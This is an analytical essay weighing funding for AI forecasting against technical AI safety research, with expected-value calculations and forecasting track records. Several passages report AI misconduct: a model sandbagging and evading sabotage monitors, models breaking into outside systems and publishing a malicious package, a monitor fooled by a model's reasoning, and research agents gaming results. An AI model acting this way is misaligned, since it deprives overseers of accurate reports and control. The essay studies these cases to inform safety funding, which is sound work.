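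A recent case favours the second group. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. By late November, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which is on the list. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. If the proof holds up, that forecast was right to consider this likely but allowed far too much time for it.

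Forecasters have started to correct their estimates upward, so a user who adds a large correction may count the same evidence twice. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, panel members raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did.

People who follow AI closely may do better than a general panel. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a yearly survey of 421 people, most of whom found it on X or in a newsletter. They tended to be early in their careers, to expect advanced AI fairly soon and to think a catastrophe likely. About half the questions concerned real-world effects rather than benchmarks. Even this group expected AI companies to earn less revenue than they did. This is evidence against the common belief that enthusiasts overestimate AI's practical impact,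 but it is only one result from one year.

Some forecasters grade their own predictions, as the AI Futures Project has done with the early ones in its scenario, *AI 2027*. Its staff know what they meant, but they also decide which sentences count as predictions and how closely events have to match. The scenario describes one path with dates and no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Lifland, who helped write it, was pleasantly surprised that readers had mostly judged it by whether events were moving in its direction, which is an easier test than whether the dates were right.

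Stating probabilities in advance makes forecasts easier to assess, but someone may still have to judge whether they came true. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores its author's own ten predictions, half given a probability of about 80% and half about 20%. One was that an AI would play Pokémon, or a similar game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude finished Pokémon Red in May but took about 112,000 steps, so someone has to decide whether a ten-year-old would have done better. Funders should prefer scores from an outsider who applies rules written beforehand.

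### The spread on timing

The arrival date of advanced AI matters more to a funder than any benchmark score, and forecasts of that date differ by decades. The table shows median dates from 2026.

| Forecasters | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | About 2028 to 2030 |
| Panel superforecasters | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2028 |
| Panel experts | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2030 |
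| Panel's public sample | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | 2037 |
| Panel superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Panel experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

The 2029 and 2050 forecasts are for different milestones, so the 21 years between them don't measure disagreement. Someone could consistently expect an automated coder in 2029 and AGI in 2050. The automated coder only has to make human programmers unnecessary. The panel's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in occupations far beyond programming, on at least 90% of the valuable tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half the panel also has to agree that it exists.

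The panel's experts and superforecasters make similar forecasts to the AI Futures Project about software tasks. Most of the disagreement seems to be about what happens next, particularly whether AI that can write code will speed up AI research enough to automate everything else soon afterwards.

The panel's date also applies only if AGI arrives this century. The median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. If one person held both forecasts, they would give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 50% chance by the late 2050s.

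Suppose the funder choosing between agendas S and L counts AGI by 2039 as early. The panel's 20% is below the 38.5% threshold, so a funder who trusts the panel should fund L. A forecaster who expects automated coders to speed everything up might say 80% (an invented figure), and a funder who trusts that forecaster should fund S. A funder who trusts both equally is back at even odds, where S is worth 6.5 microdooms. Learning which of the two is right would raise the expected result to 7.7, a gain of 1.2, even though the date would remain uncertain.

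Disagreement among experts makes good information valuable, but it also shows that existing forecasts haven't supplied it. If they had, informed people would disagree less. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. Another survey of similar people would probably measure the disagreement more precisely without resolving it.

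The record on benchmarks favours forecasters who expect fast progress. The funder at even odds should therefore lean further towards S, which they were going to fund anyway. A funder who gave the faster forecaster only a 20% chance of being right would have put the probability of early AI at 32% and chosen L. If the recent results were twice as likely on the faster view, this funder should raise the faster forecaster's chance of being right to 33% and the probability of early AI to 40%. They should then switch to S, though the gain is only 0.2 microdooms.

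### Why a good benchmark record says little about catastrophe

Forecasts of catastrophe differ even more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger worked together to find out why. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Under the invented 1% threshold from the earlier example, the concerned group should fund AI safety and the sceptical group should fund pandemic preparedness.

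People's records at forecasting benchmarks are a poor guide to whose estimates of long-run risk to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants gave risk estimates similar to everyone else's. Experts and superforecasters were also almost equally accurate on the resolved questions, so their overall scores give no reason to prefer either group's estimates.

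One reason is that capable AI causes a catastrophe only if it goes wrong and people fail to stop it. Suppose the sceptics' 0.12% comes from a 30% chance of sufficiently powerful AI and a 0.4% chance that it then causes a catastrophe, while the concerned group's 20% comes from 80% and 25%. (These splits are invented.) Benchmark results might persuade the sceptics to raise their 30% to 80%, but they can't show how a powerful system would behave when nobody could correct it. If their 0.4% stayed the same, the sceptics' overall estimate would rise to 0.32%, still below the 1% threshold and about a sixtieth of the other group's.

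Waiting for the outcome won't show which group is right in time either. A 20% risk spread evenly over 75 years is about 0.3% a year. If a reader trusted both groups equally and ten years passed without a catastrophe, their trust in the concerned group should fall only from 50% to about 49%. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be too late to act on the forecast.

Intermediate events can provide more evidence. The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would be strong evidence against the superforecasters' accuracy on timing, but it wouldn't settle whether either group is right about the danger.

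Forecasts also become less accurate further into the future. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, but 2050 is more than 8,000 days away. Researchers have scored at least one set of 25-year human forecasts, which Astral Codex Ten calls the one encouraging exception in a field that has to concentrate on the short term.

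### Forecasts made by AI systems

The best AI forecasters usually consist of a general model such as Claude or ChatGPT inside a program that leads it through a long research process. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, tests AI forecasters on a regularly updated set of questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. Others come from prediction platforms and more often require judgement about one-off events.

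When ForecastBench began, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later measured a gap of 0.017 Brier points, about a year's progress, and extended the trend to predict parity in November 2026. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. As before, extending the trend gave a fairly accurate forecast that slightly underestimated the speed of progress.

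The latest scores for superforecasters and the best specialised AI are almost equal. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), a newspaper column by the economist Tim Harford, reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for general models without special preparation. According to Epoch AI, 100 on this scale is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

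A real difference between the AI systems and the superforecasters could be too small for the data to show, so "statistically indistinguishable" doesn't mean equal. The comparison also depends on adjusting for difficulty, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later. *The copier line* notes that the superforecasters' overall score gives their 57 resolved platform questions the same total weight as 521 database questions, so half the score depends on a small sample. Good Judgment, whose business is selling superforecasters' predictions, says in *Not So Fast* that AI hasn't equalled superforecasters in its client work, though it acknowledges that the sample is small. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters, which should give a better comparison.

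Contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions don't need the adjustment. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. One person built the winner in under 150 hours, spending a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. The human entrants weren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and the contest covered only about four months.

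Metaculus also runs a series that matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. The *FutureEval Spring Results* explain that the organisers chose the bots by their performance on other questions, so a lucky run on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. A score of zero means a tie, and the bots' score relative to the professionals was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a difference far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

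The best AI systems are about as good as very good human forecasters on ordinary short-run questions. But the questions that matter most for AI risk are conditional, such as what would happen if a funder backed a certain policy. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Specialists told Astral Codex Ten that AI systems probably still trail top superforecasters on these questions. The institute is now testing AI systems on a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe the effect.

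AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated AI progress. Telling a system to assume that advanced AI is close doesn't fix this, because the system then raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the assumption implies.

### Cheaper forecasts and better ones

Rosenberg thinks AI may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster to produce. It already has for some questions. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while one from FutureSearch's system costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

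Making a forecast cheaper does far less to reduce risk than making it more accurate could. Cutting the price from $10,000 to $100 frees $9,900, which in the running example would fund enough technical research to reduce risk by about 0.005 microdooms. Raising the forecast's accuracy from 70% to 80% would add 0.65 microdooms for the funder at even odds, or 0.065 if uptake is 20% and there is a 50% chance that someone else would have supplied the same information. A funder with $10 million to allocate could already afford a $10,000 forecast, so price was probably never the main obstacle.

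Low prices matter more when a decision needs many forecasts. A causal estimate might combine ten background conditions, each either true or false. That makes 1,024 cases, far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI system. An organisation could also get forecasts for decisions too small to justify a panel. Rosenberg expects users to be able to add confidential documents.

But a large number of forecasts can't make up for poor ones. In the summer Metaculus series, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the best ten. Many bots also depend on the same few language models, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

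A philanthropist considering whether to pay human forecasters can now get an AI forecast almost for free, so the human forecasters are worth their fee only if they add enough to it. With the same uptake and the same chance of another source, each percentage point of accuracy above 61.5% is worth about 0.0065 microdooms to the funder at even odds, the same as $10,000 of extra spending on S. A $10,000 panel would therefore have to be at least one percentage point more accurate than the AI. On short-run questions, the evidence no longer supports assuming that a panel would be.

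Nobody has shown that people or machines can answer long-run questions about AI accurately enough to act on, so the funder can't assume that a human panel would be worth its fee on those questions either. Paying people makes more sense when they build models that explain the disagreement over timing or provide a new baseline for testing AI forecasters. Taking part can also benefit forecasters in a way that reading a machine's answer doesn't. Harford cites research by Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes, who found that entering forecasting tournaments made people less politically polarised.

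## What additional technical research achieves

Technical research should have to meet the same standard of proof as forecasting. Nobody can observe the catastrophes a safeguard prevents, so published estimates of technical research's impact rest largely on judgement.

### Published estimates

The forum post that introduced the microdoom estimated that an extra career averts 10 microdooms in one model and 49 in another. The first model assumes that risk falls linearly by ten percentage points as the workforce grows from 350 people to 10,000. The second assumes logarithmic returns and an ideal workforce of 100,000 that would lower the risk by 20 points. A third model assumes that the 350 people already at work together lower the risk by ten points, and that a tenth of them produce 90% of the benefit. Under those assumptions, the average person averts 286 microdooms and the median person 31.

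None of these risk reductions is based on evidence. The logarithmic model implies that the first 350 people have already removed about ten percentage points of risk, which a sceptic has no reason to accept. Its estimate is also sensitive to the size of the field. With 3,000 people instead of 350, the next career would avert about 6 microdooms.

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, built a more careful model in order to compare AI safety with research on foods that people could produce without sunlight. On average, their inputs put the risk from AI at about 5.4%. They expected 500 safety researchers by the time dangerous systems arrive, and assumed that doubling the total work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. With logarithmic returns, the next researcher achieves 1.4 times the average of those 500 extra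 people. Each new researcher also draws in others, for a total of 2.3. Using the average of every input, one career averts

0.054 × (0.03/500) × 1.4 × 2.3 ≈ 0.00001,

or about 10 microdooms. A career costs $6 million on average, so that is roughly 1.7 microdooms per $1 million.

But the inputs are very uncertain. The 3%, for example, could be anything from 0.1% to 10%. When Denkenberger and colleagues drew thousands of combinations at random, the middle 90% of results ran from about 0.02 to 10 microdooms per $1 million, assuming a catastrophe means losing humanity's whole future. They adapted the model from earlier work, some of it unpublished, and warn that errors in the model itself could matter more than uncertainty in the inputs. They also work on resilient foods, which scored higher than AI safety, so they had some reason to rate AI safety low, though two of the four had also published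 on AI safety. One simplification favours AI safety, because the model counts the work of the extra 1.3 researchers but not their salaries. Including the salaries would cut the 1.7 to about 0.75.

The table converts these results to the $2 million grant in the running example, at $6 million per career.

| Estimate | Microdooms per $2 million |
|---|---|
| Forum post, straight-line returns | 3.3 |
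| Forum post, logarithmic returns | 16 |
| Forum post, average impact of current staff | 95 |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, middle 90% of results | 0.04 to 20 |
| Running example (invented inputs) | 1.1 |

The 95 is an average and not a marginal value, so a funder shouldn't use it.

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) uses models from the Center for AI Safety that measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years, a unit that doesn't require an estimate of risk. One unit is a year's work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them). The models give more weight to more capable people and more relevant topics, and less to later work. A professor counts as ten scientists, and work done a year from now counts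 for 20% less than work done today.

Paying a talented scientist $500,000 to research trojans (hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model) for a year scores 84 quality-adjusted years. Most of that score comes from two judgements, that the scientist is ten times as able as average and that the topic is ten times as relevant as robustness. A $5,200 social event at a machine learning conference scores 150, because it might slightly shift the later research of many attendees. In these models, the event is therefore worth more than $880,000 spent on the scientist. The analysis is meant as a starting point for discussion, and it notes that social events are hard to scale up.

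Converting these scores to microdooms requires assuming how many microdooms a year of work averts. If a year of the talented scientist's work averts 0.22 microdooms, as in the running example, the social event averts about 0.4. If one quality-adjusted year averts 0.22, the event averts 33, which is thirty times as many as the $2 million technical team averts.

Estimates for training programmes can also leave out most of the cost. A comment on *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates 333 quality-adjusted years of work per $1 million, assuming that the camp spends $30,000 for each new researcher, who then works for ten years. This excludes the researchers' salaries. With salaries of $400,000 a year included, $1 million pays for about 2.5 years of work. The programme is still a bargain if employers have money for salaries and can't find good people to hire.

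### Success on measurable problems

There is better evidence for the separate factors in the score, starting with the chance that research finds a solution. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme on ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks. For each failure, five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. The agents worked for up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

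The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% would therefore score one half. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on even one scored zero overall. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

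According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the safety gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also improved scores on the hidden benchmark, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%.

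This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. The human participants could not test and revise their ideas, and Chen and colleagues treat the result "less as a direct comparison than as evidence for a division of labor". The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so part of it is luck. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of three points, the one with the best score would appear about eight points better than it was. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have had better ideas than the participants.

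The methods may also have side effects that the tests were too small to detect. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. All ten reported methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. A company might not accept such a drop in a product.

Other work from Anthropic and its fellows has had similar results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces safety failures with little human help, and Anthropic reports that agents outperformed people at training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Research can clearly succeed when a benchmark measures the failure. But how often a model deceives a tester is only a proxy for how dangerous it is, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether their improvements persist after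 extensive further training on other tasks.

### Methods that developers use

Leading developers adopt safety methods, including expensive ones. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of the GPT-6 Astra release, the company trained the model with new techniques for resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools for outside customers, which it says has a "significant compute cost". Inside the company, it monitors the model's actions and written reasoning, and a new model must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. When stricter security rules delayed many of the company's Astra workloads, OpenAI moved the safety and alignment workloads to the approved systems first.

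A company chose to publicise these examples, so they can't be used to calculate an adoption rate without also counting the methods that companies ignored. The running example's 40% is probably too low for a method that a company's own staff developed to fix a problem with its product, and too high for a typical paper from outside the company.

A company can also adopt a method but not use it where the danger arises. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests, which developers normally run without the filters that protect the public product. Anthropic later found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. If 30% of the risk comes from testing and internal use, a filter that every company installs only in its public products has an effective adoption rate of at most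 70%.

### Methods that stop working

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a safeguard that depends on reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes it as one way companies check that agents aren't taking unauthorised actions. OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called it valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

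In September 2026 OpenAI said that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Fortune links the problem to a new architecture, in which some of the reasoning is no longer in ordinary language.

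OpenAI's other results are more reassuring, and suggest that a model can become safer overall while one of its safeguards gets weaker. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often with Astra as with Sol.

A safeguard's effect on today's models matters less to a funder than its effect on models that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a method removes half the risk now but loses half its effect with each new generation of models. If the danger comes two generations later, the method will remove an eighth of the risk, and the $2 million team's 1.1 microdooms will fall to about 0.27.

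Some improvements do carry over to new models. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs when Anthropic recreated the situation. Two newer models did so in about 30%, which is still a high rate. Anthropic suspects that updated training helped, and found that more alignment exercises made a model less likely to explain away evidence that its actions had real effects. But Anthropic has doubts about how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

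### Replaceability

Estimates of how much work other people will do have to start from the field's current size. *Safety Research & Resources*, a compilation of other people's figures, puts the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 600 in 2025, growing by 21% a year. The underlying count covers organisations that work openly on AI safety. It includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, but omits many academics and company staff who do similar work under other names. The compilation also cites an 80,000 Hours estimate that several thousand people work on major AI risks, including those at companies and universities.

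Spending figures are even less reliable. Longterm Wiki, another compilation, puts philanthropic funding in 2024 at $110 million to $130 million. At the running example's $400,000 per person, 3,000 people would cost about $1.2 billion a year, roughly ten times that amount. Companies would presumably pay for much of the difference.

Denkenberger and colleagues argued in 2022 that the billions of dollars already committed to AI safety would fund all of its highly valuable projects by default. Their argument is most convincing for problems that drive away companies' customers. For example, a developer has a strong commercial reason to fix an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a web page. If others will do 50,000 person-years of work on such a problem, ten times as much as in the running example, the $2 million team averts only 0.11 microdooms.

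Independent checking is harder for companies to supply themselves, because they can't provide an outsider's judgement of their own models. Philanthropic funding for it is therefore less likely to replace company money. Anthropic, for example, has signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but corrected itself after a fuller analysis and concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned.

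### When agents do the research

Automated research could make human researchers' work almost worthless on some problems. In Chen and colleagues' study, an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding training compute, while the human researchers earned $150. At $4 an hour, $2 million would buy 500,000 agent hours, about as many hours as 250 people work in a year. If an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, which is a generous assumption, and only this funder had agents, adding 250 person-years to the other 5,000 would avert about 53 microdooms.

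But other groups can buy agents too. If the rest of the field's work also grows fiftyfold, to 250,000 person-years, the funder's $2 million again averts 1.1 microdooms, because returns are logarithmic and depend only on the proportional increase in work. The field's chance of solving the problem in time rises from 42% to 85%. A team of five people working without agents would avert only 0.02 microdooms.

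That calculation treats people and agents as interchangeable, but they aren't if people have to choose the problems and check the results. People chose the ten failures in the study and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before accepting it. Their ideas about methods were less useful. The 30 runs that started from a human idea performed about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

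Suppose agents produce 1,000 promising methods a year, and companies will adopt only those that a person has checked. If one person can check 20 a year, five more people add 100 usable methods a year. If those five would have developed only ten a year without agents, automation has made them ten times as productive. If a benchmark can check the methods instead, companies don't need the five people.

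Human checking is likely to matter most on problems without a good benchmark, such as supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors, because an agent's mistakes could pass unnoticed. Even where scores were clear, the study's monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running a method in the hope of a lucky result. Anthropic thinks the monitors caught most of the cheating because Claude still tends to reveal it in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. So the case for hiring people is strongest for designing measurements and catching errors, and weakest for proposing another way to raise an existing score.

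### Research that does harm

Michael Dickens complains that safety work makes AI easier to sell. His complaint would apply to a model that resists hidden instructions, since customers could trust it with riskier work. Anthropic has released the software behind the automated study so that others can align their own models, but someone could adapt the same process to improve a model's capabilities.

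Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, ask whether efforts to make AI safe could bring catastrophe closer. A safeguard could do this by encouraging a company to run more dangerous systems. If the safeguard halves the risk but the company responds by running systems twice as dangerous, the benefit disappears. In general, a safeguard that removes a share *S* of the risk stops helping once the underlying danger grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *S*).

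Defenders can reply that competition would push companies towards more capable systems with or without the safeguard. That is plausible for leading companies, but less so for a hospital or an army that would not use the system without the safeguard. Forecasting could also cause this kind of harm, because forecasts raise awareness of AI risk. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker's concern that raising such awareness may have helped to bring about DeepMind and OpenAI.

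There is better evidence that technical research can give false assurance. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and Anthropic says its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". One of Anthropic's newer monitors would also have missed the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the whole environment was simulated.

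Suppose a model has a 10% chance of a severe flaw, and an audit would catch 60% of such flaws without raising false alarms. After a clean audit, the chance of a flaw is 0.04/0.94, or about 4.3%. A company that wrongly believes the audit catches 95% of such flaws would put the chance at 0.6%. If the company releases models only when the chance is below 2%, it will mistakenly release this one.

Whether the audit does harm depends on what the company would have done without it. A company with a 2% threshold would have held the model back, so the overrated audit creates a 4% chance of releasing a flawed model. At a company that would have released the model anyway, the same audit cuts that chance from 10% to 4%. Auditing research does the most good at careless companies, provided they act on bad results, and can do harm at careful ones that trust it too much. Publishing how often an audit misses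 known flaws would reduce the harm.

Researchers may not be the best judges of this balance. One participant in the discussion *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks* (s-risks are risks of suffering on a vast scale) thinks that they and others who have spent years on AI safety are probably biased towards believing that it helps. Much of the evidence on adoption and success also comes from companies describing their own work.

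### How wide the range is

In a pessimistic but reasonable case, the $2 million team averts about 0.03 microdooms if the problem is crowded, with 50,000 person-years of other work, and the method loses three quarters of its effect before the danger arrives. In an optimistic case, where the problem has only 500 person-years of other work and the method lasts, the team averts about 11 microdooms, or about 400 times as many. Denkenberger and colleagues' range of 0.04 to 20 is similar, partly because both calculations assume logarithmic returns.

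In the pessimistic case, the research could do more harm than good, because the one microdoom of possible harm in the earlier calculation would far outweigh the benefit. But a factor of 100 in the range comes from uncertainty about how much work other people will do on the problem, and a funder can reduce that uncertainty before making a grant by asking companies what they plan to fund.

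## How the time remaining affects the choice

A safeguard has to be in use before the danger arrives, and a forecast has to be ready even earlier, before someone chooses what to work on. Suppose a method takes three years to develop and one more to install, and the first systems that could cause a catastrophe are six years away. A funder must then start the research within two years. A forecast that takes three years to produce would come too late to inform that decision, however accurate it was.

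Some funding decisions are made within weeks. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a $10 million grant for an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder approved it 12 days after the first conversation. A week-long superforecaster panel could have informed that decision, but a survey lasting several months would have finished too late.

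### What to do early and what to leave until later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered when people should do each kind of work. His reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. After spending ten years making self-improving AI safer, someone may find out that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have helped more, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. If she had started later, she would have had a better idea of what to work on.

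Other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. If a movement is building up the wrong skills, it gains more by changing course sooner. Training and better management bring benefits over more years. Money and recruits can multiply, and Ord thinks an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He is least sure about "serial depth", the need to finish one stage of research before starting the next. This is a reason to start early, but the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

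Forecasting helps set the direction of later work, so this argument favours funding forecasts first and technical research later. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He didn't calculate either figure. He made exceptions for early research that attracts academics to the field or shows whether a risk is credible.

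The argument is weaker now because less time is left. In 2014, Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he recommended concentrating on direction and growth for the next decade, which ended in 2024. His median for transformative AI is now 2038, which is 12 years away instead of the 25 to 35 he assumed then. Researchers can also test safeguards on capable systems that didn't exist in 2014, so they should have a better idea of which problems need solving.

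### Work that matters only if the danger comes soon

Someone who thinks AI will probably come late might still do more good by preparing for it to come early. Cotton-Barratt (2015) explains in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that work on a risk has diminishing returns, so extra work achieves more when the total will be small. Many people will have time to work on a danger that comes late, but only people working now can prepare for an early one.

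He compares AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with AI that arrives in the 50 years after that ("later"). With 1 standing for soon and 2 for later, the value of extra work on the soon problem, divided by its value on the later one, is

(*p*₁/*p*₂) × (*n*₁/*n*₂) × (*r*₂/*r*₁).

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* measures how relevant today's work will be to it, and *r* is the total work it will receive before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on the soon problem was about three times as valuable as work on the later one, even though the researchers thought AI was four or five times as likely to come later.

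In the running example, five person-years averted about ten times as much risk when others would do 500 person-years of work as when they would do 5,000. If others will put 500 person-years into the early problem and 5,000 into the late one, the team should choose the early problem whenever its probability is above about 9%.

This model assumes that today's work doesn't attract more work in future. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumes that it does, and that total work on each problem keeps growing exponentially until the deadline. He then multiplies the probability ratio only by the ratio of the work already done on the two problems, which had a median of 3. The result is 0.66, so later-focused work is about one and a half times as valuable. He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models.

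The estimates were rough. In the first model, the lowest answers to the three questions together give a ratio of about an eighth, and the highest give about 150. Forecasts have also changed a lot since 2015. Someone who now thinks the two periods are equally likely would replace 0.22 with 1. If the other medians stayed the same, the ratio would be 15 in the first model and 3 in the second, so both would favour work on the soon problem.

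A better forecast of the date would rarely change that conclusion. With those medians, the soon problem is the better choice if the chance that people will face it is more than about 6%, or 25% in the second model. A funder who is sure that chance is between 40% and 60% would learn more by finding out how much work each problem will receive.

### The cost of waiting for a forecast

Suppose the funder at even odds between agendas S and L waits a year for a forecast before spending the $10 million, and the delay reduces the programme's value by a fifth (an invented figure). S was worth 6.5 microdooms without the delay, so waiting loses 1.3. A forecast that is right 70% of the time adds only 0.55, so the funder should start S without it. Perfect information would be worth waiting for, because it adds 2.5.

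The delay also reduces what the forecast adds. With perfect information, the funder averts 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 microdooms after a year's wait, so waiting gains 0.7 rather than 1.2. To break even, a forecast has to add 1.625 microdooms, so it must be right about 86.5% of the time. A less accurate forecast can justify a shorter wait. If the programme loses value evenly over the year, the break-even wait is between four and five months for the 70% forecast, and about nine months for one that is right 80% of the time.

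The funder can usually do better by starting S at once and paying for the forecast alongside it. Suppose the programme spends $2 million a year for five years and the forecast takes one year. The funder can then still move the remaining $8 million to L, which preserves four fifths of the forecast's gain and avoids the delay. The table shows the total microdooms averted under each plan. The last column assumes that L also loses a fifth of its value because it starts a year late.

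| Forecast | Wait a year, then choose | Start S, then move money if advised | Start S, but L suffers from its late start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time | 5.64 | 6.94 | 6.50 |
| Right 80% of the time | 6.16 | 7.46 | 6.92 |
| Perfect | 7.20 | 8.50 | 7.86 |

In the last column, the 70% forecast adds no value because L is too weak to justify a switch. But starting at once beats waiting in every row. The table leaves out the price of the forecast and the cost of replacing one team with another, which could be large if S and L need different skills. If the funder can't move any money after the start, starting at once is worth 6.5 in every row, so waiting for perfect information becomes the best plan.

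### Choices that are hard to undo

An early forecast is worth more when the choice it informs is hard to reverse. Suppose everyone will know in a year whether AI is coming early. A funder who can switch each year at no cost needs today's forecast only for the first $2 million of a $10 million budget, so the 70% forecast is worth 0.11 microdooms. If the funder has to commit all $10 million today, the same forecast is worth 0.55 microdooms.

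Many grants last longer than a year. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Long grants help organisations hire and plan, but they can leave funders with less money to redirect in response to later forecasts. A funder could keep some flexibility by making part of each grant conditional on a review.

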